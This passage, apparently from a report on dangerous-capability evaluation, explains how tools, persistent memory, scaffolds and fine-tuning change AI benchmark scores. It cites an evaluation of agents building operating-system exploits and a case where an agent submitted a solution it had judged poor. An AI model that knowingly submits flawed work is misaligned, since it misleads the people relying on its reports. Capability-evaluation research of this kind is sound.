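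Extra tools can lower a score. Each one adds text to the input and another choice at every step. Vercel, a web development company, had an internal agent called d0 that turned employees' questions into database queries. It succeeded on four out of five test queries. After the engineers removed nearly all of its specialised tools and let it read the underlying files with ordinary commands, it succeeded on all five, and the average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues list this as a cut from 15 tools to 2 that raised success from 80% to 100%, but the code Qu published in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* shows 17 tools at the start.

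One extra query is very weak evidence, and the engineers rewrote the instructions at the same time. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) adds that Vercel sells the software it built the new version on. ZenML also suspects that a newer model explains some of the gain, but Qu's code specifies Claude Opus 4.5 in both versions. A more basic problem with the "fewer tools" reading is that one of the two remaining tools could run any command. That tool could do much of what the removed tools did and a good deal more, so the change probably increased the agent's range of possible actions.

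Adding a single well-chosen tool can raise a model's score. Zhang and colleagues report that WarpGrep, a search assistant, raised scores on the programming test SWE-bench Pro by just over two points across several models, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who wants a model's best score therefore has to try more than one set of tools, not only the largest.

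### Tools that other people add

Vercel's engineers could list their tools, but in many products other people decide part of the list. A connector links a model to a service where the user already has an account, such as a file store or an email provider, and may let the model act there as well as read. A tool marketplace is a catalogue where outside developers publish tools for users to switch on. ChatGPT's 2023 plugins were an early version.

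ChatGPT agent launched with what OpenAI called first-party connectors, which OpenAI itself provided, so the company could in principle test each one. An open marketplace has no fixed list of tools to test, because new tools appear after the evaluation and developers can change existing tools without renaming them. If a tool runs on its developer's own servers, the model's company may not see the change. Even a strict marketplace's rules apply only to the company's own product, because programmers who build their own software around the model can describe any function in the input and connect it to a program that carries it out.

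Limits on one tool do not automatically apply to others. At launch, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT agent's terminal to downloading images and certain datasets, mainly to protect users from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit this restriction. The restriction would not apply to a separate tool with its own network connection.

Most tools in a marketplace will not affect the results of a test of dangerous capabilities, so trying them one by one would waste effort. A capable model with a command line and a Python interpreter can write its own version of many simple tools, so an evaluator who supplies those two already covers much of the marketplace. But tools that provide something a model cannot write for itself, such as a licensed database, permission to place orders, or a machine in a laboratory, deserve separate tests, even if none are available yet.

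An evaluator can imitate a tool, because the model receives only a description of it and the text it returns. For example, the evaluator can describe a laboratory robot, let the model send it instructions, and write back the results a real robot might give. This resembles O'Brien and colleagues' method of putting a missing document into the input by hand. It is harder to do well, because a document is the same whoever supplies it, while an imitation robot that never spills, jams or contaminates a sample would make the system look more capable than it is.

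## Memory kept between tasks

Memory is the component that evaluators most easily assume has no effect, because an empty memory is harder to notice than a missing laboratory robot. The entries that would raise the system's score come from work it has not done yet.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffold puts back into its input. The scaffold can carry information between tasks only by saving text or programs when one task ends and bringing some of them back when the next begins. Finding a saved entry works much like searching a document store, except that the system wrote the documents.

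*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes a typical cycle. After the agent finishes a task, a language model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then turns the record of the attempt into short lessons, each with a title and a one-sentence description. It draws methods to repeat from successes and mistakes to avoid from failures. When a new task arrives, the program finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the model's instructions, without changing its weights.

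A memory entry can also be a program, so the model doesn't have to work out the same steps again. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) mention the early example of Voyager, a 2023 system that acted in a simulated world and built up a library of executable skills.

### The score after n tasks

In the notation S(M, c), the configuration c includes the contents of memory. To show how the score changes as memory fills, it can be written as S(M, c, n), where n is the number of tasks the system completed before the one being scored, and c now covers everything except what those tasks left in memory. A plot of S against n is a learning curve. Different sequences of earlier tasks can leave different memories at the same n, so the score should be an average over several sequences.

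Most tests give each task to a fresh copy of the system so that one attempt cannot affect another. For example, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deletes the whole test environment after every attempt. This is good practice for most purposes, but every attempt then measures S(M, c, 0), however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

Suppose a user could put the system through at most N tasks within the budget and time that define the reachable configurations. The capability missed by testing with an empty memory is then:

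(the maximum of S(M, c, n) for n from 0 to N) − S(M, c, 0)

The formula uses the maximum, not the score at N, because learning curves can fall. A memory is a file, so its owner can copy it at its best point and restore it later.

### The Game of 24

The largest effect on record comes from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 of these puzzles in sequence, along with a Python interpreter. Each model kept a page of notes and revised it along the way, and nobody told it which answers were right.

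| Setup | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions, no memory | 10% | 12% |
| Full instructions, memory kept empty | 19% | 10% |
| Similar earlier attempts pasted in, no notes | 6% | 11% |
| Notes revised after each puzzle | 93% | 14% |
| Notes revised before each puzzle, using similar earlier attempts | 99% | 14% |

The headline result is GPT-4o's rise from 10% to 99%. The second row is a fairer baseline because that setup already had the instructions for writing and running code. Memory added 80 points over that baseline.

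Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried combinations of the numbers and operations until one gave 24, and it saved the program in its notes. Four numbers have at most 24 orders, with 64 choices of operators and five ways to place the brackets, which makes at most 7,680 expressions, and a computer can easily check them all. Because the puzzles differ only in their numbers, this one entry was enough, and the model reused more or less the same program for later puzzles.

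GPT-4o could evidently write this program without memory, but not reliably. A user who knew the trick could presumably have got much the same result by typing it into the instructions. Memory let the system save the trick after finding it once and reuse it in later tasks.

The 99% is an average over the whole sequence, including the start, when the notes were empty. Since the model missed only one puzzle in 100, its accuracy almost certainly jumped within the first few. Evaluators could have seen most of the effect by giving one copy ten puzzles in a row, but they would have seen none of it by giving each of 100,000 puzzles to a fresh copy.

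Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same opportunity but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score stayed flat. On another puzzle, which asked for the missing operators in an equation, its score rose from 56.4% with an empty memory to 100% with notes, so its result on the first puzzle was a poor predictor of how much notes would help on the second.

### When the tasks vary

An entry helps only with later tasks that share whatever it describes, so such a jump is unlikely on varied work. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 57.1% both with an empty memory and with the version of the memory system that had scored 99% on the Game of 24. Claude improved from 60.1% to 68.7%. On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, Suzgun and colleagues report that Claude's score rose from 23.3% to 50.0%. Claude already scored 36.7% with the full instructions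 and an empty memory, so the notes added four correct answers.

ReasoningBank gives a better idea of the effect on ordinary computer work. Its memory started empty, and the tasks arrived one at a time. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as shops and forums, adding the memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Flash gained 4.6 points and Pro gained 3.4.

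The evidence that these lessons carry over to new kinds of task is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues emphasise the gains on tasks that span several websites, but they tested only 29 of these, so memory added one or two completed tasks per model. They also tested the agent in unfamiliar domains on another benchmark, Mind2Web. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.6% of steps right with memory and 31.9% without, but it completed only 1.6% of whole tasks with memory, up from 1.0%.

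*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain on fairly varied tasks. Its system, ACE, keeps its memory as a list of separate entries and edits them one by one. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.5% when it started with a memory filled from training tasks, and to 56.1% when it started with an empty one. The tasks differ but use the same applications, so a lesson about how one application works is useful in many tasks. The paper notes that a game with a fixed strategy, such as the Game of 24, may need only a single rule.

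### Wrong lessons and unhelpful ones

AppWorld also suits a memory because failed code usually produces an error, so the system can detect that something went wrong. Without reliable feedback, a system can save its mistakes as lessons. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues withheld the correct answers, accuracy at labelling financial documents fell from 70.7% without memory to 67.3% with ACE. On financial calculations under the same conditions, it rose from 67.5% to 78.5%.

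Some errors do little damage. The judge in ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time on shopping tasks, but the agent's success rate hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. A wrong lesson can persist, though, because it affects later answers and the system writes new lessons from them. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty entry can spread to similar problems just as a good one does.

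A model can also lose useful lessons when it rewrites its notes. In one AppWorld run with Dynamic Cheatsheet, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no memory.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) followed newer models over 400 steps of abstract puzzles. Each model ran inside a coding agent and could inspect, revise and delete its own memory entries.

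| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps | Best minus no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | 12 |

An evaluator who measured only the start and the end would conclude that memory was useless or harmful for three of the four models. But a user who saved GLM 5.2's memory at its best point would have a system that solved twice as many puzzles. The peak scores are probably slightly too high, since each is the highest of several noisy measurements, and GPT-5.5's two-point gain may be noise.

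Rewriting the notes seems to cause much of the harm. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote its notes from correct solutions to 33 puzzles, each of which it had solved without memory at least once in ten runs. Its average score on those puzzles fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that models merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Keeping the original records of earlier attempts worked about as well as the summarising methods they tested. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports that on tool-use tasks, several memory methods did worse than retrieving similar past tasks. In the Game of 24, however, GPT-4o did far better with notes than with pasted attempts. An evaluator who wants the best score therefore has to test both.

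An agent can retrieve an entry that is correct but wrong for the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested skills, which are files of expert instructions. Agents performed worse when they had to decide which files to load, and the search was harder when the files came from a collection of 34,000. More detailed entries don't necessarily help either. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), where the available tools change over time, adding full tool descriptions to ReasoningBank's lessons cut the success rate from 36.9% to 30.3%.

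### Skills written by experts and by models

A system can also use memory that someone else supplies, and SkillsBench measures the effect. Its skill files contain instructions and sometimes scripts for a class of tasks, but may not include the solution to any particular task. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

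All three systems tested did worse with skills the models had written themselves than with no skills, by between 8.1 and 11.5 points. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, with different systems and a slightly different number of tasks. Neither figure shows whether agents can learn from experience, because the models wrote the skill files before anyone had attempted the task, under instructions not to solve it. Li and colleagues also audited twelve runs from two of the systems and found that in ten of them the agent never opened the files.

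The result for expert-written skills is more useful to an evaluator because it shows how much a model can gain from a good memory, whoever wrote it. It probably overstates the gain for a typical user. Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills and rated their average quality at 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for those in the benchmark.

### Agents that learn in use

Two studies from 2026 test whether agents improve through the kind of repeated work they would do after release. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of related tasks in six fields, including sales forecasting and querying an unfamiliar database. The tasks in a sequence share hidden regularities, such as which tables hold which products, that a system can discover only by working through the tasks. It scores each task with and without the history of earlier tasks and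 calls the difference the gain, which is S(M, c, n) − S(M, c, 0) in the notation above.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its input, closed 25.4% of the gap between its score without history and the maximum, but it learned almost nothing in three of the six fields. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, plain history gained 20.1%, while ACE gained only 8.6% at more than three times the cost. The conclusion is less clear for Mem0, a memory product that gained 20.2%. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), collects other studies in which a purpose-built memory failed to beat a simple baseline.

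Tablan and colleagues found larger improvements in simulated customer service at a bank. Their agents worked through 97 tasks four times, and even the agent without memory could search about 700 policy documents. After a failure, the agent with memory received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule from it. Memory raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate, averaged over all four rounds, from 24.8% to 39.7%. Even when told only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large with memory had 1.6 times the success rate it had without memory.

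Every round used the same 97 tasks, however, so an agent that had seen the correct actions for a request was later tested on the same request. The results show that an agent can retain a correction, which is valuable in a business with recurring requests, but not that it handles new requests better. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory product they tested.

After the memories were frozen and swapped, Mistral Large gained 22.4 points over its own baseline by reading the memory Claude had built, and Claude gained 6.6 points from Mistral's. The test reused the tasks the memories were built on, but the result means a user can start with another model's memory and skip the n tasks it took to build.

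### Testing with a full memory

The direct way to measure a learning curve is to run a long sequence of related tasks and save copies of the memory along the way, for example after 10, 50 and 200 tasks. The evaluator then turns off writing to memory and tests every copy on the same set of new tasks, so that remembered answers aren't mistaken for useful lessons. The zero-task baseline should use the full instructions with an empty memory, as Suzgun and colleagues did. Otherwise, the effect of the instructions will be counted as an effect of the memory.

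The choice of tasks in a sequence matters as much as the sequence's length. A varied sequence may show little improvement, but someone misusing the system may repeat one kind of task many times, which is closer to the Game of 24. Evaluators should include at least one sequence of very similar tasks. They should also run the tasks in several orders, because one early discovery can affect the results of every later task.

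An evaluator can use fewer resources by preloading the memory with expert-written skills, or with a store built by a stronger model, and then running the ordinary test. Someone has to check the preloaded files for leaked answers. In one SkillsBench task, a model's own skill file listed every item the grader would check, so the success that followed was due to leakage. The preloaded entries may also be poor, so a low score doesn't rule out a gain from better ones.

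Shared memory is the hardest case to test. Tablan and colleagues built a product that makes one agent's lessons available to every agent connected to the same store, across users and models, so n counts everyone's tasks. If, hypothetically, 1,000 users each ran ten tasks a day, the store would receive lessons from 10,000 tasks daily, and a test sequence of 100 tasks would represent about 15 minutes of use. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench run to tens of tasks, and those of Zhang, Lin and colleagues to 400 steps, so neither provides much evidence about a store of that size. A large store might perform worse than a small one if constant rewriting damages it. Before release, an evaluator can approximate a large store by pooling the lessons from many agents' test runs. After release, the developer can test a copy of the actual store.

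## Agent scaffolds

The scaffold assembles every input to the model, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and saved lessons. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven scaffolds, nearly all of them for programming, which vary greatly in size. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It runs the same basic loop as Codex but never condenses the history, and it stops a task early only when it reaches a step or cost limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools and can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are other copies of the model with their own instructions.

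### What the scaffold controls

One design choice is how much of the history to keep in the model's input. Keeping all of it is simple, but on a long task the useful details become hard to find among old output. Summarising saves space but may drop something the model needs later. Zhang and colleagues found that agents with an uncompressed history often got close to a correct software fix, then lost the relevant details or ran out of steps. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that adding compression to mini-SWE-agent could lower its score on ProgramBench, where the agent has to write a whole program.

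The scaffold also determines how the model calls tools. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. Hu and colleagues added separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files, which was one of the two changes that helped most reliably. The other was adding subagents with narrow jobs suited to the benchmark, such as reviewing the program before submission. Subagents for general stages of software work, such as design or testing, could make results worse.

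Some scaffolds require a plan before the model acts. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested whether a plan helps more than extra text does. In simulated customer service for a shop, some runs received a plan written in advance for that task, and others received the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policies. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. This result measures how much a good plan helps when the model is given one, and the experiment did not test how well models write their own.

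The same paper tests a final check in which the model reviews up to eight recent messages and then accepts or rejects the result. The model rejected 83 of 137 wrong results, but also 16 of 92 correct ones. The check could not raise the success rate because it ran after the work had ended. Checking raises a score only if the scaffold then lets the model fix the problem or pick another answer.

Retry rules matter when a tool times out or the model sends a malformed request. One scaffold may return the raw error and use up a step, while another waits, tries again and sends back a short explanation. (Restarting the whole task is a separate and more expensive way to raise a score.)

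Stopping rules determine how much of the budget goes to useful work. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and in OpenCode, a free coding agent, with the same prompts, tools and call limits. The tasks required working attacks on operating systems. Claude Code solved 31 of 70 cases and OpenCode solved 20. On ten Linux tasks that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode made 1,800 tool calls and Claude Code made 878. OpenCode hit the call limit in six of those tasks and submitted an attack to the final checker in only five. On one group of Windows tasks, OpenCode solved six and Claude Code solved five.

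### The GAIA study

The most careful published comparison of scaffolds outside programming is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), by an independent researcher. The paper uses GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered his predictions before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

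The baseline scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays all three roles. The planner writes a plan, the actor carries it out with tools, and the rater judges the answer and can send it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives accuracy on Level 2, with lost runs counted as wrong except in the last column.

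| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, all runs | Gap, lost runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

Starace's headline figure is the 28-point gap for Opus, which leaves out runs that a software fault ended early. The 14-point gap comes from the same experiment but counts those runs as wrong answers. The fault occurred when Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the test software could not read. It ended 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs in Planner-Actor-Rater and 53 in planner-then-executor, but none in ReAct.

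The true gap probably lies between the two estimates, because the runs left out might have gone worse than the others even without the fault. Starace traced the fault to runs in which the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the input. This suggests that the runs were long, and long runs may come from harder questions.

A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. Nearly all of Opus's gap is between ReAct and the other two, so the tools could explain most of it. Opus's scores on the two scaffolds with identical tools differed by 4 points, or by about 1 point with the lost runs removed.

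In that cleaner comparison, moving from Planner-Actor-Rater to planner-then-executor still lowered Haiku's score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11. These changes are stronger evidence than the 28-point figure that the structure of the loop matters, and they show that neither structure is better for every model.

Starace planned to leave the models' reasoning mode on, but turned it off because its cost was unpredictable. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use, when reasoning is on. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and every incomplete combination involved an Anthropic model. The answers to these questions are public, and Starace did not run the planned check on GAIA's hidden test set.

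He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the lost runs removed, the gap on Level 1 shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on Level 2 it was 26, 22 and 28 points for the same models. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in the baseline, had the smallest Level 2 gap, but Gemini, the second most accurate, had a gap of 17 points. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the choice of scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

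### Model, scaffold and interaction

Zhang and colleagues go further than Starace with their claim that the scaffold often matters more than the model. They reason that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but cannot recover from an error that the scaffold never reports. To make the claim testable, they split the variance of the benchmark scores B(M, H) into three parts:

total variance = variance of the models' averages + variance of the scaffolds' averages + interaction

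Each model's scores are averaged over all the scaffolds, and each scaffold's scores over all the models. The interaction is the variation in scores that these averages don't explain. It is large when a scaffold helps some models much more than others. If it is large enough, the ranking of the models depends on which scaffold the tester chose.

One study tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold kept the full history and never retried a failed tool. The improved one compressed the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failures up to three times. The full one added checks after every step and could return the agent to an earlier state.

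| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold while keeping the same model shifted the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold shifted it by 2.5 to 5 points. Under the formula, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance in these nine scores, the model for 3%, and the interaction between them for 9%. Zhang and colleagues report a scaffold-to-model variance ratio of 7.8 to 1, which is lower than 88 to 3 because they add the interaction to both the scaffold's share and the model's.

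The result depends heavily on the choice of models. The paper chose these three because a coding leaderboard placed them within a point of each other, so the models' share was bound to be small. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every scaffold, the same formula would attribute 85% to the model and 14% to the scaffold. This doesn't refute the paper's claim, which is limited to comparable models, but the percentages apply only to this set of models and scaffolds.

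The ranking changes are less certain. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals among nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on one extra solved task in 200 attempts.

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the standard scaffold, SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the top six models in SEAL. These figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor, not from a controlled experiment. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found that the effects of scaffold and model were closer in size, with differences of up to 19.4 points between scaffolds for one model and 22.8 points between Claude models in one scaffold.

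### Simple scaffolds that keep up

Several direct comparisons found much smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three free scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of them, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. The largest difference, 8 points, was four tasks and borderline statistically significant. However, Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, including a shared guide to methods such as debugging, which removed one of the usual differences between scaffolds.

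The scaffolds differed much more in token use. With Qwen, the scaffold called Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly forty times as many. That ratio is doubtful because Goose's figure works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that resends its history each time, and Vats and Golev mention that the scaffolds count tokens differently. OpenCode and the third scaffold, OpenHands, both report detailed counts, and OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands. Larger differences do occur elsewhere, though. Vats and Golev cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which two scaffolds differed 65-fold in input tokens and by 5.7 points in score.

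The 100-line mini-SWE-agent does surprisingly well in these comparisons. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far richer system. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 73.6% and 69.8%, respectively, in their makers' own products. The test had only 53 tasks, so these gaps amount to one task and three tasks, respectively. On research tasks, *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports a success rate for Opus 4.7 of 68.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 62.2% in Claude Code.

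METR measures most models in its own scaffolds. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that these were "almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex" and therefore hid real progress. A METR researcher replied that the organisation had tested both products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives the details. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

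METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple ReAct loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

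The test may still understate what the two products can do, because they normally work with a person checking in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve their results.

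Simple scaffolds do not perform best in every study. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models did notably better in their makers' products than in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. The agents made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in those products, which suggests that part of the gain came from doing more work.

### When the scaffold matters

These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies compare different things. The largest gaps in scores appear when one scaffold is poorly suited to the task. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks with a scaffold built for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one. When both scaffolds are well designed and give the model a command line, enough steps and clear error messages, scores usually differ by less than ten percentage points.

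A scaffold's effect is hard to measure on tests that are too easy or too hard. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) attributes 2.7% of the variance in results to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold, nearly the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. Differences between tasks account for another 32%. But the best systems solve up to 99.4% of this benchmark, so a better scaffold can improve results very little. At the other extreme, Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of the Windows attack tasks every time in both Claude Code and OpenCode.

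Hu and colleagues help explain why stronger models sometimes depend less on the scaffold and sometimes more. On SWE-bench Verified, the advantage of OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. The 0.8-point difference that Guo and colleagues report for Opus 4.5 fits the same trend. The benchmark's tasks are mostly local repairs, and a strong model needs little help with them. Hu and colleagues then tested ten models on more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, where only the stronger models could make good use of a complex scaffold.

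In Starace's results, the gap likewise shrinks on the easier level and stays large on the harder one. Both studies ran the models with reasoning off, so the pattern needs to be checked in normal use. If it holds, evaluators of dangerous capabilities have particular reason to try a richer scaffold, because their tasks tend to be hard.

Training also matters because a model may have learned to work in a particular scaffold. *ANCHOR* (2026) moved several models from OpenCode to another coding agent, Cline. On one measure, GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while Qwen-3.5-Flash gained 14.1 points. The paper does not identify the cause. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained that model in many scaffolds to prevent dependence on any one of them. Across eight configurations, its scores still ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on one programming test and from 84.1% to 90.6% on another,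 and minimal scaffolds did best on both.

Average scores also don't show which tasks each scaffold solves. In the tests of attacks on operating systems, Claude Code was clearly better overall, solving 31 of 70 cases, but OpenCode solved six that Claude Code did not, bringing the combined total to 37. Running a weaker scaffold as well can therefore reveal more of what a model can do. Whether the published score should come from one standard scaffold or the best available one depends on its purpose.

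### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed one of the largest gaps yet between setups. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the non-profit ARC Prize. In a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it became the first model to score 100%, which ARC Prize verified. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both of Astra's scores in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

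Astra's scores of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup made to suit it are both correct for their configurations. A tester who used only the standard setup would have missed 29.7 points. The choice of setup also affects how the models rank, because Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, ahead of Astra. The standard-setup scores are the right ones for comparing the two models, while the 100% is the relevant score for judging what Astra can do.

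The two totals do not show which part of the adapted setup caused the difference, or how much Fable 5.2 would gain from a setup adapted for Anthropic's models.

### Scaffolds improved by models

Adapting a scaffold to a model used to require an engineer. Zhang and colleagues cite LangChain, a software company that raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, by improving the instructions, adding checks and making other changes to the surrounding software. The tuned scaffold did worse when LangChain paired it with a different model.

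Models can now do much of the work of revising scaffolds. Barbaste and colleagues describe Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a system that automatically revises an agent's scaffold using detailed records of the agent's runs. It can change the tools, the memory, the subagents and the software that handles messages between the model and its tools. AHE started from a scaffold much like mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line, and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

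AHE tested the changes separately and found that the gains came from the tools, the message-handling software and the long-term memory, while the rewritten instructions alone did not help. An evaluator who tries only different prompts may therefore miss most of the gains an automatic search would find.

An automatic search can also overfit. If it tries many scaffolds on the same tasks and keeps the one that scores highest, some of the improvement will be luck, and some will come from tricks that work only on those tasks. The remedy is to test the final scaffold on tasks the search never used. AHE's scaffold also worked with models from other families, which is some evidence that its gains didn't come only from quirks of one model.

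The benefit of a scaffold still varies with the model. *MetaFORGE* (2026) optimises scaffolds for writing programs that run on many processors at once. On one task at three sizes, it improved the program's running time by 69% to 99% with OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-max and by 29% to 74% with Claude Sonnet 5. On the same task, however, Claude did better at dividing the work evenly between processors.

Automatic improvement makes more configurations reachable, because users no longer need the skill to design a scaffold. It can also be inexpensive. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues cost $215.79 for 1,800 attempts, or about 12 cents each. At that price, trying 50 scaffolds on 100 tasks would cost about $600, plus the cost of the model that writes them. The model that writes the scaffolds can be different from the one under test, so a stronger model released a year later could write a better scaffold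 for an older model and raise the older model's capabilities without changing its weights.

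## Fine-tuning after the evaluation

Unlike a new scaffold, fine-tuning changes the weights that evaluators tested. A test result applies to the fine-tuned model only if the extra training added no significant capability. How easily anyone can check that depends on who did the training.

### Who can change the weights

A developer can keep training a model after releasing it and can rerun any test, if it is willing to pay for both. The developer knows what it changed, but outsiders may see only a new version name, and sometimes not even that, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

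Customers can fine-tune a model through a service without holding the weights. The customer supplies examples and pays a fee, and the company trains a separate copy on its own computers. The company can read the examples, refuse the job or test the copy before the customer uses it, but the public sees none of this. Reading the examples is not enough, because common, benign datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

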